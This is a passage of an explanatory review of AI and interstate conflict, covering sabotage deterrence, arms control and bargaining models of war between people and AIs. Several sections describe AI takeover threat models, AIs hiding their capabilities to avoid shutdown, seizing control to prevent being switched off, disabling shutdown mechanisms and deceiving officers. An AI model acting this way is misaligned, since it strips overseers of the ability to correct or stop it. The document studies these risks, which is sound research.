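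The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, concede that nuclear powers threaten to hit back after an attack, whereas under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it can do harm. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and expect it to last for some years, until governments can reach an agreement they can verify.

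Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that governments would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects even without a plan to do so. They also advised governments to make this arrangement safer by talking about their limits, accepting inspections and leaving AI projects open to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default outcome, but with great uncertainty about how stable they would be.

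### The critics and the replies

Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. But AI improves gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask at what point China would strike. A country could reach superintelligence through a series of steps, each too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose one red line, a large number of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals, for example, have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no one has tested how severe the attack would have to be. The argument is fair for attacks, which everyone recognises when they happen, but less convincing for research, where a company can let AI do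 a little more of the work each month and honestly say that people are still involved.

A red line is also useless if nobody can tell when a rival crosses it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that the plan is circular. Threats of sabotage are supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a government cannot tell when to carry out its threat. Even developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and spies know less. If automated research took only weeks to reach superintelligence, rivals might notice too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put it at months or years.

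Sabotage may also fail. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could spread their computing over many sites, put it underground or rebuild what they lost. MIRI notes that engineers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of the machines it might have reached. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, the American and Chinese players sabotaged each other constantly, which slowed AI down but never stopped it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leading models still need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Protecting them would take time and money, which would slow down the country that tried it.

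Both sides may be right, because delaying a rival by a year can be valuable to a country that is ten months behind. But the threat of delay alone is a weak deterrent when the winner would dominate the world. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. To deter such a country, its rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which means escalating towards war.

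The most serious objection is that a state considering sabotage may fear the resulting war as much as its target does. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Washington might also take their threats for a bluff.

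Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that their proposals only reduce them. This is true if rivals would turn to sabotage anyway. But if China would otherwise have let American companies carry on, convincing it that the companies' work threatens its survival would create a new danger.

Delaney later put numbers on the forecast in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He gives a 60% chance that China would then carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down in response. Multiplied together, these give MAIM about a 25% chance of working, which is low for a policy whose failure could mean nuclear war. The numbers are guesses, and he admits that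 the last two affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to hit back hard.

MIRI would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Satellites and inspectors can detect buildings far more easily than they can judge a model's capabilities. But governments would also give up many of the benefits of advanced AI, and companies would fight hard against that.

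### Reassurance, treaties and resilience

The leading country could try to reassure its rivals instead of threatening them, an approach Patell and Guest call restraint. The United States would show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy other states, even if it could. It could make public promises, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow, or look for technical safeguards that would make such an attack impossible.

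Patell and Guest name two difficulties. A penalty that would hurt the United States today, such as a damaged reputation, might matter little once it dominated the world. A government's intentions can also change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. Hendrycks and Khoja think American promises would not reassure Russia, for example.

But a promise of restraint does not have to be fully convincing. In the earlier example, the declining country attacked because war was worth 40 to it and it expected nothing from peace. If it saw an 80% chance that its rival would keep the promise of an equal split, peace would also be worth 40. If it thought the shift in power had only an even chance of happening, a 60% chance that the rival would keep its promise would be enough. If it thought the chance of a shift was less than one in five, it would keep the peace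 without any promise. Since nobody knows whether superintelligence would bring decisive power, even modest reassurance could prevent a war.

Treaties would bind both sides if each could check that the other was complying. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use nuclear agreements as their model and show that AI is far from meeting it. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can detect a dangerous ability in an AI model. Fujimoto and Benz suggest studying limits on the computing power behind military AI and, in the meantime, having governments share more information about their military systems. They concede that the treaty against biological weapons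 still has no formal verification system after decades of talks, and that AI will probably be harder to check.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a weapon from a civilian product and can examine it without learning other secrets, and that AI meets neither condition. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware. Katzke and Futerman use the same theory to reach a more hopeful conclusion, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. Their conclusion is plausible for a secret government project, but doubtful if superintelligence comes from the same data centres and training methods as commercial chatbots. Shulman and Armstrong's worry about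 hidden research would also return if superintelligence ever needed less computing power.

In *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty to Constrain the Risk of War from a Militarised Artificial Superintelligence*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) propose that states give up war itself before superintelligence arrives, with a separate convention on cyberweapons and AI. They fear that a state could use superintelligence to conquer the others, or that a superintelligence could wage war on its own initiative. The United Nations Charter has banned most uses of force since 1945, and states have often ignored it, so a new treaty would add little unless something made them keep it.

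Some researchers at RAND would rather make countries less vulnerable to attack. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little, an idea they take from how the superpowers stabilized their nuclear rivalry (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026). Mazarr similarly prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war (*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*).

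This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world, rivals may fear a well-protected project enough to attack before its defenses are complete. If it would bring only a large but bearable advantage, protection makes an attack pointless and tensions can ease. A government therefore needs some view of how much military power superintelligence would bring to choose sensibly between the two approaches.

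Two other RAND researchers, Mitre and Predd (2025), warn against judging such plans by a single danger. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* lists sudden "wonder weapons", a shift in the global balance of power, non-experts who gain the means to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act as independent agents, and instability between states. A policy that solves one problem can worsen the others. Racing may secure the wonder weapons, but it raises the danger of war and of losing control of AI. Sharing the technology would ease rivals' fear of falling behind, but it could also put it in the hands of terrorists. Fearon thinks that is a bigger threat to physical security than an AI-driven attack by a great power. MAIM is meant to address the balance of power and runaway AI, even though it adds friction between states.

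### Where cooperation stands

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a worldwide slowdown in September 2026. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that his own company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

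In December, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median forecast in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and the decision binds no other company. The delay may still give Anthropic time to fix faults in its own model, but it hardly changes what a worried government in Beijing would see.

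Only governments could make all developers slow down, and they are moving away from doing so. Trump has refused to work with Xi on governing AI. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. A treaty or an agreed scale of escalating sabotage would need both the United States and China, but either country could begin working on restraint and resilience without the other.

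## The view that the machines would become the adversary

Some researchers think people could lose control of advanced AI, so that nobody could correct or stop a system whose actions they opposed. They therefore doubt an assumption behind most arguments about a race to superintelligence, that some government will command the machine it builds. A system outside human control would be an adversary in much the usual military sense, with its own aims, plans for achieving them and the means to resist. A country could win the race and then face the system it built as an enemy.

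### Goals, power and the means to resist

Developers do not write an AI system's goals into it. They train the system by rewarding behaviour they like, and it may learn something different from what they intended. Suppose an air force trains a system to keep as many aircraft as possible ready to fly, and scores it on reports from the squadrons. The system might learn to get aircraft repaired or to get good reports, and nobody could tell the difference until someone checked a hangar. (To say that an AI has a goal is to describe what it reliably does, and implies nothing about feelings.)

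A slightly wrong goal may be only a nuisance in a weak system, but it is more dangerous in a capable one because power helps with almost any goal. The air force's system could keep more aircraft ready, or produce more good reports, if it controlled the repair budget and nobody could switch it off. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence, and it doesn't require any hatred of people or wish to rule them. But training might teach a system to avoid certain methods, so the danger depends on how reliably developers can do that.

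The third requirement is the ability to resist. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind today's chatbots, thinks AI may soon have it. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tries to stop them, even Donald Trump, is as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

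Christiano said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of it taking over would be about even. He hopes the actual chance is much lower, because he does not expect development to go quite that fast, but he thinks the risk is exceptionally high even with realistic government policies. He has no model for calculating the risk and says any figure is a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

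If the chance is 15%, a takeover is unlikely but far too probable to ignore. His estimate may have risen since, because he said in November that recent progress had alarmed him. One expert's judgment is weak evidence for any particular number, but defence ministries spend heavily on preparing for wars they consider less likely than this.

In October Christiano told reporters that within 6 to 18 months there might be AI systems that would be very hard to defeat if they chose to "fight openly against humans" (BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*). Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's view that an AI could instead recruit human allies and play people with different aims against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame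 the AI, the government or a technology company.

Suppose a general orders troops to cut the power to a data centre, and their officers receive convincing messages that the general is staging a coup. Only some would obey, and the resulting conflict could look more like a civil war, with people on both sides, than a battle against robots.

### Why opposed goals need not lead to war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies the bargaining model of war to people and AIs and asks why they would fail to reach a deal that spared both sides the cost of fighting.

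He considers AIs that have goals conflicting with people's, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will do and planning around it. The limit on power excludes systems too weak to be dangerous and systems so strong that they would have no reason to bargain. He defines war as any large, violent and sustained conflict fought for some goal, so it need not involve states.

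Millions of separate AI systems would need some way to act together. Goldstein suggests that they could hold online polls, pool money through cryptocurrency and use cyberattacks to punish systems that broke an agreement. They might start with labor strikes against companies that employ AI workers, then pay jointly for research that benefits them all. Later they might fund a police force to protect themselves, and eventually collect taxes. A large enough company run by AIs could also rival a state.

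These steps would probably take years and give people plenty of warning. But AIs could also fight without a government, as guerrillas do, or take over a weak state by winning a civil war. A swarm of identical copies would need even less political organisation. In a July 2026 incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents divided up tasks and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

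### When both sides expect to win

Suppose people and AIs are in the same position as the two equally strong countries in the earlier example, with resources worth 100 to divide and a war that would cost each side 10. Each expects 40 from fighting, so any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 is at least as good for both as war. (Goldstein's version has war destroy a share of the resources. His printed formula for the top of this range appears to contain a slip, because at even odds it gives the same number as the bottom.)

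Now suppose each side thinks it has a 65% chance of winning. Each expects 55 from a war (65 minus 10) and will not accept less in a deal. Their demands add up to 110, but there is only 100 to share, so no deal is possible.

A little overconfidence doesn't rule out a settlement. If each side gave itself a 60% chance of winning, each would want 50, and an equal split would just satisfy both. But overconfidence on one side alone can prevent a settlement. If the odds are even and the AIs know it, but people give themselves a 95% chance, people will demand 85 and the AIs 40, for a total of 125 when there is only 100 to divide.

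Goldstein thinks mistakes like this are especially likely between people and AIs. An AI's score on a programming test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war. Nobody has fought such a war before, and familiar weapons may be useless. Nerve gas, for example, would not damage a data centre. AI systems may also behave differently outside the conditions in which they were tested, and even their developers cannot fully explain how they reach decisions.

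But uncertainty alone does not cause a war, because both sides might settle on similar odds or both might be too pessimistic. If each side gave itself only a 35% chance, each would accept as little as 25, and a deal would be easier than before. Goldstein therefore needs a reason to expect the two sides to disagree about the odds. He suggests that people and AIs may analyse the same information differently, and that many people will assume AIs can never be more than obedient tools. A government that believes this will be almost certain of victory and see no one to bargain with.

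Each side may also exaggerate its strength to get better terms. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that an AI could have the opposite motive. If people would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI may do best by hiding its ability, even if its goals agree with theirs. In Mohseni's model, this happens when hiding is easy enough and highly capable AIs are not too common. People would then see weak test results and become more confident when they had least reason to be.

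### When one side is growing stronger

Even two sides that agree on all the facts may fight if power is shifting between them, as states do in preventive wars. AIs could make this problem worse by gaining strength faster than any country has.

Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1 to divide. People would have a 0.7 probability of winning a war now but only a 0.1 probability of winning one later. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and whoever wins now keeps all the resources in both periods.

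- If people fight now, they can expect 1.3 (0.7 × 2, minus 0.1).
- If they keep the peace, the most they can get now is 1, which would mean that the AIs gave them everything. Later, the AIs could expect 0.8 from a war (0.9 minus 0.1), so they would leave people no more than 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to people.

People would attack even if the AIs offered to give up everything they had today. A war now is worth only 0.5 to the AIs (0.3 × 2, minus 0.1), so both sides would do better with a deal that gave people 1.4 and the AIs 0.6 over the two periods. But the AIs would then have to leave people at least 0.4 in the second period, when they could get more by fighting, and nothing would force them to keep the deal. The AIs can also work out that people would attack, so they might attack first.

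Whether people have reason to attack depends on the size of the shift. If their later chance of winning were 0.3 instead of 0.1, peace could be worth as much as 1.4 to them and they would have no reason to attack. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may begin to improve one another. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because the two sides may be able to keep adjusting their deal when power shifts gradually.

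Some deals would shift power between people and AIs. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AIs and may get them worse terms in the next negotiation, while being allowed to improve themselves would make them stronger. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over the Golan Heights, where the high ground gives whichever side holds it a military advantage, so neither can safely concede it.

People have one advantage over a declining state because they build the rising power themselves. A company can decide not to train its next model, whereas a government cannot simply tell its neighbour to stop growing. While an AI is weak, a preventive attack may only mean switching off a computer. If people acted together, they could probably avoid the situation in the example.

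Rivalry between countries makes it harder to stop development that seems unsafe. Gibbs reports that Christiano worries the United States might decide further development is unsafe only after important technology has already reached an adversary. It would then have to either continue with something it considered dangerous or stop while the other country carried on. Christiano thinks this is one of the most likely ways for things to go very badly.

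### Why such a war might be hard to limit

Enemies sometimes limit a war without signing anything. The strategist Thomas Schelling explained this with focal points, conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to recognise. A focal point can be a border, a river or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons.

Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side should choose limited war only if it thinks there is a better than even chance that the other will too, and a good focal point can give it that confidence.

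Many of the focal points that help limit wars between people would be missing in a war between people and AIs. Armies may spare enemy civilians partly to protect their own, but AIs might have no civilians. They might also have no cities or borders, and their data centres may stand in human cities, where an attack on the machines would also kill people. A ban on biological weapons would protect only the human side.

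AIs would still have something to lose, such as computing hardware and electricity. Goldstein borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard and suggests publishing a "price list" that would match each human city with a particular group of computers. This might deter AIs that depended on those computers, but it would do little against a system with copies hidden elsewhere. The lack of focal points also has more bearing on how destructive a war would be than on whether one would start. To prevent a war, it seems more important to measure AI abilities well and avoid sudden shifts in power.

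### When AI is far stronger

The bargaining model becomes much less useful if AIs are so strong that they are sure to win without losses. In the example with resources worth 100, they could then get all 100 by fighting and would accept nothing less in a deal. There might be no war, but only because people would have nothing to gain by resisting. Goldstein excludes this case, although anyone who expects an intelligence explosion should take it very seriously.

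Mohseni compares what people would get from peace with what they had before AI. His model has a fixed amount of resources for people and AIs to share. In one case, AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, so people need only a third of them to live as well as before.

An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them that third only if they have enough leverage. They have leverage if the AI needs something they supply, such as labour or chips, or if they could damage it should bargaining fail. Mohseni measures each as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human help. A deal that leaves people better off than before AI is possible only if the two fractions add up to more than the share people need. With a needed share of one third, his condition gives these results:

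| AI output that depends on people | AI output people could destroy | Total leverage | Could a deal leave people better off than before AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | Yes |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | No |
| 10% | 30% | 40% | Yes |
| 10% | 3% | 13% | No |

People can do the same damage in the last two rows, but the AI in the last row is ten times as productive, so the damage matters only a tenth as much. Deterrence might therefore fail as AI grows stronger, even if people keep all their weapons. To keep their leverage, they would have to be able to do more and more damage.

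That could conflict with Frelinger and Mueller's plan for a resilient AI industry, because data centres that can survive a Chinese attack may also survive an American attempt to destroy an AI that has escaped control. A government might reduce this problem by giving the data centres an internal shutdown mechanism, but it would have to keep the AI from disabling it.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get one. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and for people that may be much less than they had before AI. If failure would leave them with 20% of their former well-being, they would be right to accept a deal that left them with 30%, but they would still have lost most of what they had. Similarly, a shopkeeper may prefer paying a gang for protection to fighting it, but still be worse off than before the gang arrived.

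If talks fail, an AI could leave people poorer without violence by outbidding them for land and energy. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions on a computer and found that a good deal was possible in about 62% of them. An AI that did not care about people agreed to such a deal in only 37%, because it often had enough bargaining power to insist on worse terms. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions he chose, so they are not probabilities.

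The people who control something an AI needs may also do much better than everyone else. If many groups can sell an AI the same labour, they will compete and drive the price down, whereas a small group that controls its chips can demand far more. Human leverage might therefore protect a few companies or governments and leave most people with little.

A common objection is that an AI that doesn't need people would have no reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have. Much then depends on whether its goals have a limit. An AI that wants to complete a particular project might need few resources and could leave plenty for people. One that always wants more computing power could find a use for every field and power station, and would have to care about people a great deal to leave them enough. Nobody knows which kind of goal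 future systems will have. Mohseni also assumes that AIs will come to need people less, which might not happen if new kinds of human work keep appearing.

### A game without bargaining

A simpler model treats the risk of being shut down as an AI's main reason to fight. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, imagines an AI that gets a reward of 1 in every period it runs. In each period there is a fixed chance that people will shut it down permanently. The AI can instead seize control at the start, which subtracts a fixed amount from its reward but always succeeds and prevents any later shutdown.

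Suppose the AI values a reward in the next period 99% as much as one now, and the risk of shutdown is 1% per period. It can expect about 50.25 from cooperating. Seizing control would bring it 99, minus its losses from fighting, so it will fight if those losses are below about 48.75. A less patient AI, which values the next period's reward at 90% and faces a 10% risk of shutdown, will fight only if its losses are below about 3.7.

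People can also either trust the AI or shut it down first. Saklakov concludes that there is no stable peace if the AI would lose nothing by fighting. People who understand its incentives will shut it down, and an AI that expects this has no reason to cooperate. If the AI would lose something by fighting, both sides can keep the peace.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover always works. Suppose it works half the time and failure means permanent shutdown. The patient AI could then expect at most 49.5 from an attempt, slightly less than the 50.25 from cooperating, so it would not try even if the attempt had no other downside. Ordinary defences that make a takeover uncertain could therefore keep the peace without any change in the AI's goals.

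The risk of shutdown also stays the same however well the AI behaves. If people cut that risk from 1% to 0.1% per period, the patient AI would fight only if the losses from fighting were below about 8. People who promise never to use the off-switch remove a motive for war but also give up some of their control.

In Saklakov's model, one AI faces a single human authority, and each side knows the other's incentives. Such knowledge would make peace more likely in Goldstein's model, but it doesn't help here because the two sides cannot bargain. People cannot, for example, offer to keep the AI running in return for its restraint. Alignment prevents war in Saklakov's model because it is represented as a very high cost of fighting, so the model cannot show how to achieve alignment or how hard that would be.

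### Trade, limits and votes

If people and AIs might fight for the same reasons that states do, some of the same remedies could help. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property and make binding contracts. An AI that expects years of profitable trade has more to lose from a war.

In the example with resources worth 100, suppose a war would also end trade worth 10 to each side, so each side now loses 20 by fighting. If each still gives itself a 65% chance of winning, each will accept 45, and a deal is possible again. Trade could therefore prevent a war that overconfidence would otherwise cause.

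Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni). Mohseni argues that rights will keep the peace only while trade is worth more to an AI than breaking its promises. Courts cannot solve this unless somebody can enforce their rulings. If people are too weak, another AI must do it, and people then have to trust that AI. Property could also pay for the kind of AI police force that Goldstein describes. His proposal seems most useful while AIs are strong enough to be dangerous but still need people, and a fast intelligence explosion could make that period very short.

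Goldstein would also limit how fast AI systems improve and stop them from improving one another. In the two-period example, this could keep people's later chance of winning high enough to make peace worthwhile. Gibbs reports that Christiano similarly thinks developers should probably slow down at once, and not train larger models until they have better ways to slow down later.

Such limits would work only if rival companies and countries kept to them. A rule that stopped any AI above a certain level of ability might also lead AIs to hide how capable they were. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision on capability alone. While people can still halt development, he wants them to find ways to bind AIs to future terms, because any terms they negotiate later will reflect the AIs' greater strength.

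Political inclusion is the most radical remedy. Goldstein suggests giving AIs citizenship in existing democracies or helping them form a democratic state of their own, perhaps with territory in Antarctica. He relies on the finding that democracies almost never fight one another. Territory would also give the AIs borders, which could serve as focal points if war came.

All the evidence for this democratic peace comes from human states. An AI that could copy itself a million times might win any election in which every copy had a vote, and people could lose control without a war. Limiting the copies' votes would prevent that but might leave AIs with a grievance. Goldstein also hopes that AIs with rights would identify with the countries they live in, making it harder for them to unite against people. But that loyalty could also give each government a machine army and make wars between countries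 more dangerous.

### The singleton paradox

A single machine powerful enough to rule the world would have nobody to bargain with. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, considers what this would mean for war. Bostrom calls a single authority at the highest level of world order a "singleton" if it can solve every major global coordination problem. A singleton could be a government, but Zweibelson is mainly concerned with a superintelligent AI.

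His paradox is that such a machine might end war for all humanity or start a catastrophic one. He imagines that the United States, Israel and China are all close to building one. The first machine built might persuade the other countries to give up their projects in return for its protection, or it might attack them with nuclear weapons to prevent them from building rivals.

Zweibelson argues that nuclear deterrence has worked so far partly because leaders on both sides share a human outlook on survival, which a machine might not have. A nuclear bomb also remains a tool, while the builders of a singleton would hand control to the machine, whether they meant to or not. Even if the singleton kept the peace, people would have little say in their future. Zweibelson compares them to passengers and to zoo animals that cannot see the bars.

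He thought in 2023 that all this was probably decades away. His argument also has a difficulty, because he says a superintelligence would think in ways people cannot understand. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could predict that it would attack its rivals, or that it would want peace.

The behaviour of governments before the machine exists is easier to predict. A country that expects a rival's singleton to rule the world has a motive for preventive war, so war could begin before any singleton existed. If a singleton did appear and keep the peace, people would have no way to change the terms of that peace, good or bad.

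## The view that no singularity will come, or that it would change war less than expected

Most fears about a race to superintelligence assume that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace, and that the resulting intelligence will quickly turn into military power. Sceptics can doubt either assumption without doubting the other. Some doubt that AI will improve itself that fast. Others doubt that intelligence matters as much in war as people suppose, because armies also need factories, money, trained people and voters willing to go on fighting.

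### Walsh's case against a runaway

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but thought it improbable that they would then redesign themselves to become exponentially more intelligent. He gave six reasons, and the AI results of 2025 and 2026 have weakened some of them more than others.

One reason to doubt that a singularity will come is that speed isn't intelligence. Walsh, borrowing Vinge's example of a dog, adds that a faster dog still won't play chess. This is true, but it matters less now, because AI has not merely become faster. Two recent results concern problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. By September 2026 an AI had produced a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Naam notes in *Where's the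 "intelligence explosion"?*. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, found with the help of the company's model Claude, according to Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026).

Walsh also objects to treating human intelligence as a special threshold beyond which progress takes off. Copernicus and Darwin showed people that they are less special than they thought, and he expects AI to do the same. The objection holds, but runaway progress depends on a machine being good enough at AI research, whatever level of intelligence that takes, and not on human intelligence being special. Walsh concedes that some tipping point may exist.

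He thought one of his strongest arguments was that being good at a task differs from being able to improve the way one learns. Programs that recognised speech well in 2016 did not improve deep learning, the technique behind them, and people made every advance. Recent results have weakened this argument more than any other. AI now writes much of the code at leading AI companies, and the testing organisation METR estimated that AI help explained most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. However, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the estimate and redacted the most useful evidence.

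Part of the argument still holds, because AI still seems poor at deciding what to investigate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, according to the underlying paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, but the original authors rejected both results. The agents proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They left more than half their budget unspent. When they reviewed their own work and found faults, they added caveats and carried on in the same direction.

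Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that machines had written the answers, and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting runaway progress. But the test shows where a feedback loop might stall. If AI does half the work of research a hundred times faster and can't help with the rest, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. If only a hundredth of the work is beyond it, research goes about fifty times as fast. The speed of research therefore depends heavily on how long machines lack judgment.

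Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects it by 2030, partly because of what AI has done in fields where a computer can check the answer. Naam draws nearly the opposite lesson from those fields. A program can practise on endless mathematical problems and find out at once whether each proof is right, but nobody can check a research direction so quickly. A campaign plan is much more like a research direction than a proof, which is a reason for caution about how soon AI will be superhuman at strategy.

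The argument from diminishing returns has held up best. If a machine's first redesign makes it 50% more capable and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, it can redesign itself forever without becoming more than twice as capable as it was at the start. Research may also get harder once the easy problems are solved, an effect that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called the "complexity brake". Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He admits that the data are poor and that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

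Walsh's two remaining arguments are that intelligence and computing both have limits. Physics must set some limit to intelligence, but he has no evidence that it is close to human ability, and the new proofs suggest that it is not, at least in mathematics. The limits of computing would affect a planner who wanted to check every combination of targets for an air raid. Each extra target doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more targets in the same time. No AI result has changed this. But programs can often find a good answer without checking every possibility, as Walsh concedes, and an air force needs only a better plan than its enemy's.

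Without an intelligence explosion, a country six months behind in AI may stay roughly six months behind, and its rivals have much less reason to panic. War could still change greatly, and Walsh himself expected even quite limited AI to have a large effect on it. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without an explosion.

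### From the laboratory to the army

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the test of AI agents, are better known for arguing that AI will transform society slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. By "normal" they mean something like electricity, which took decades to change nearly everything.

Some people who hold this view distinguish what AI can do from what people do with it. Invention produces a new method, such as a language model, and innovation turns the method into a useful product. People then have to adopt the product, and organisations have to change their habits to benefit from it. For example, the invention might be a model that can diagnose engine faults from sensor readings, which a company turns into a program for air force mechanics. But the air force can fly more aircraft only when its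 mechanics trust the program enough to stop replacing sound parts on a fixed schedule. That may require new rules, new training and a different stock of spares.

In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI would have its main effects over decades, not months or years. In his July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the account holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. People who fear a race have such a break in mind, so his theory doesn't refute them. He does argue that no single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work.

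Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, thinks intelligence no longer limits AI. In a post that Raj quotes, he lists the remaining gaps as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and concludes that AI will probably soon far outperform the best people in nearly every field. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept his list and conclude that closing those gaps will take decades.

Armies may adopt AI faster than hospitals or law firms. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Scott Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat military AI as an exception, and he gives several reasons why the usual checks on adoption fail. A hospital that adopts a bad system may face lawsuits, while taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear most of the harm from a bad weapon. Secrecy hides mistakes that a court or a customer would expose.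 Fear of the enemy makes delay look more dangerous than error, and in its AI strategy the Pentagon openly accepts the risks of "imperfect alignment" over those of moving too slowly. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI can have their funding reviewed. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four rival AI companies, instead of choosing one.

These are good reasons to expect armies to adopt AI fast, but not necessarily well. Sullivan reports that AI tools let the Israeli army go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, but that outsiders can't tell how accurate the tools are. Producing targets faster doesn't by itself show that the army came closer to winning.

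### Money and organisation

Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to gain from a military invention, a country needs enough money to buy or build it, and an organisation that can change its recruitment, training and operations to suit it. An expensive invention that fits existing habits mostly helps rich powers. A cheap but disruptive one can help a weaker country more, because the leading army has less reason to abandon the methods that made it the leader.

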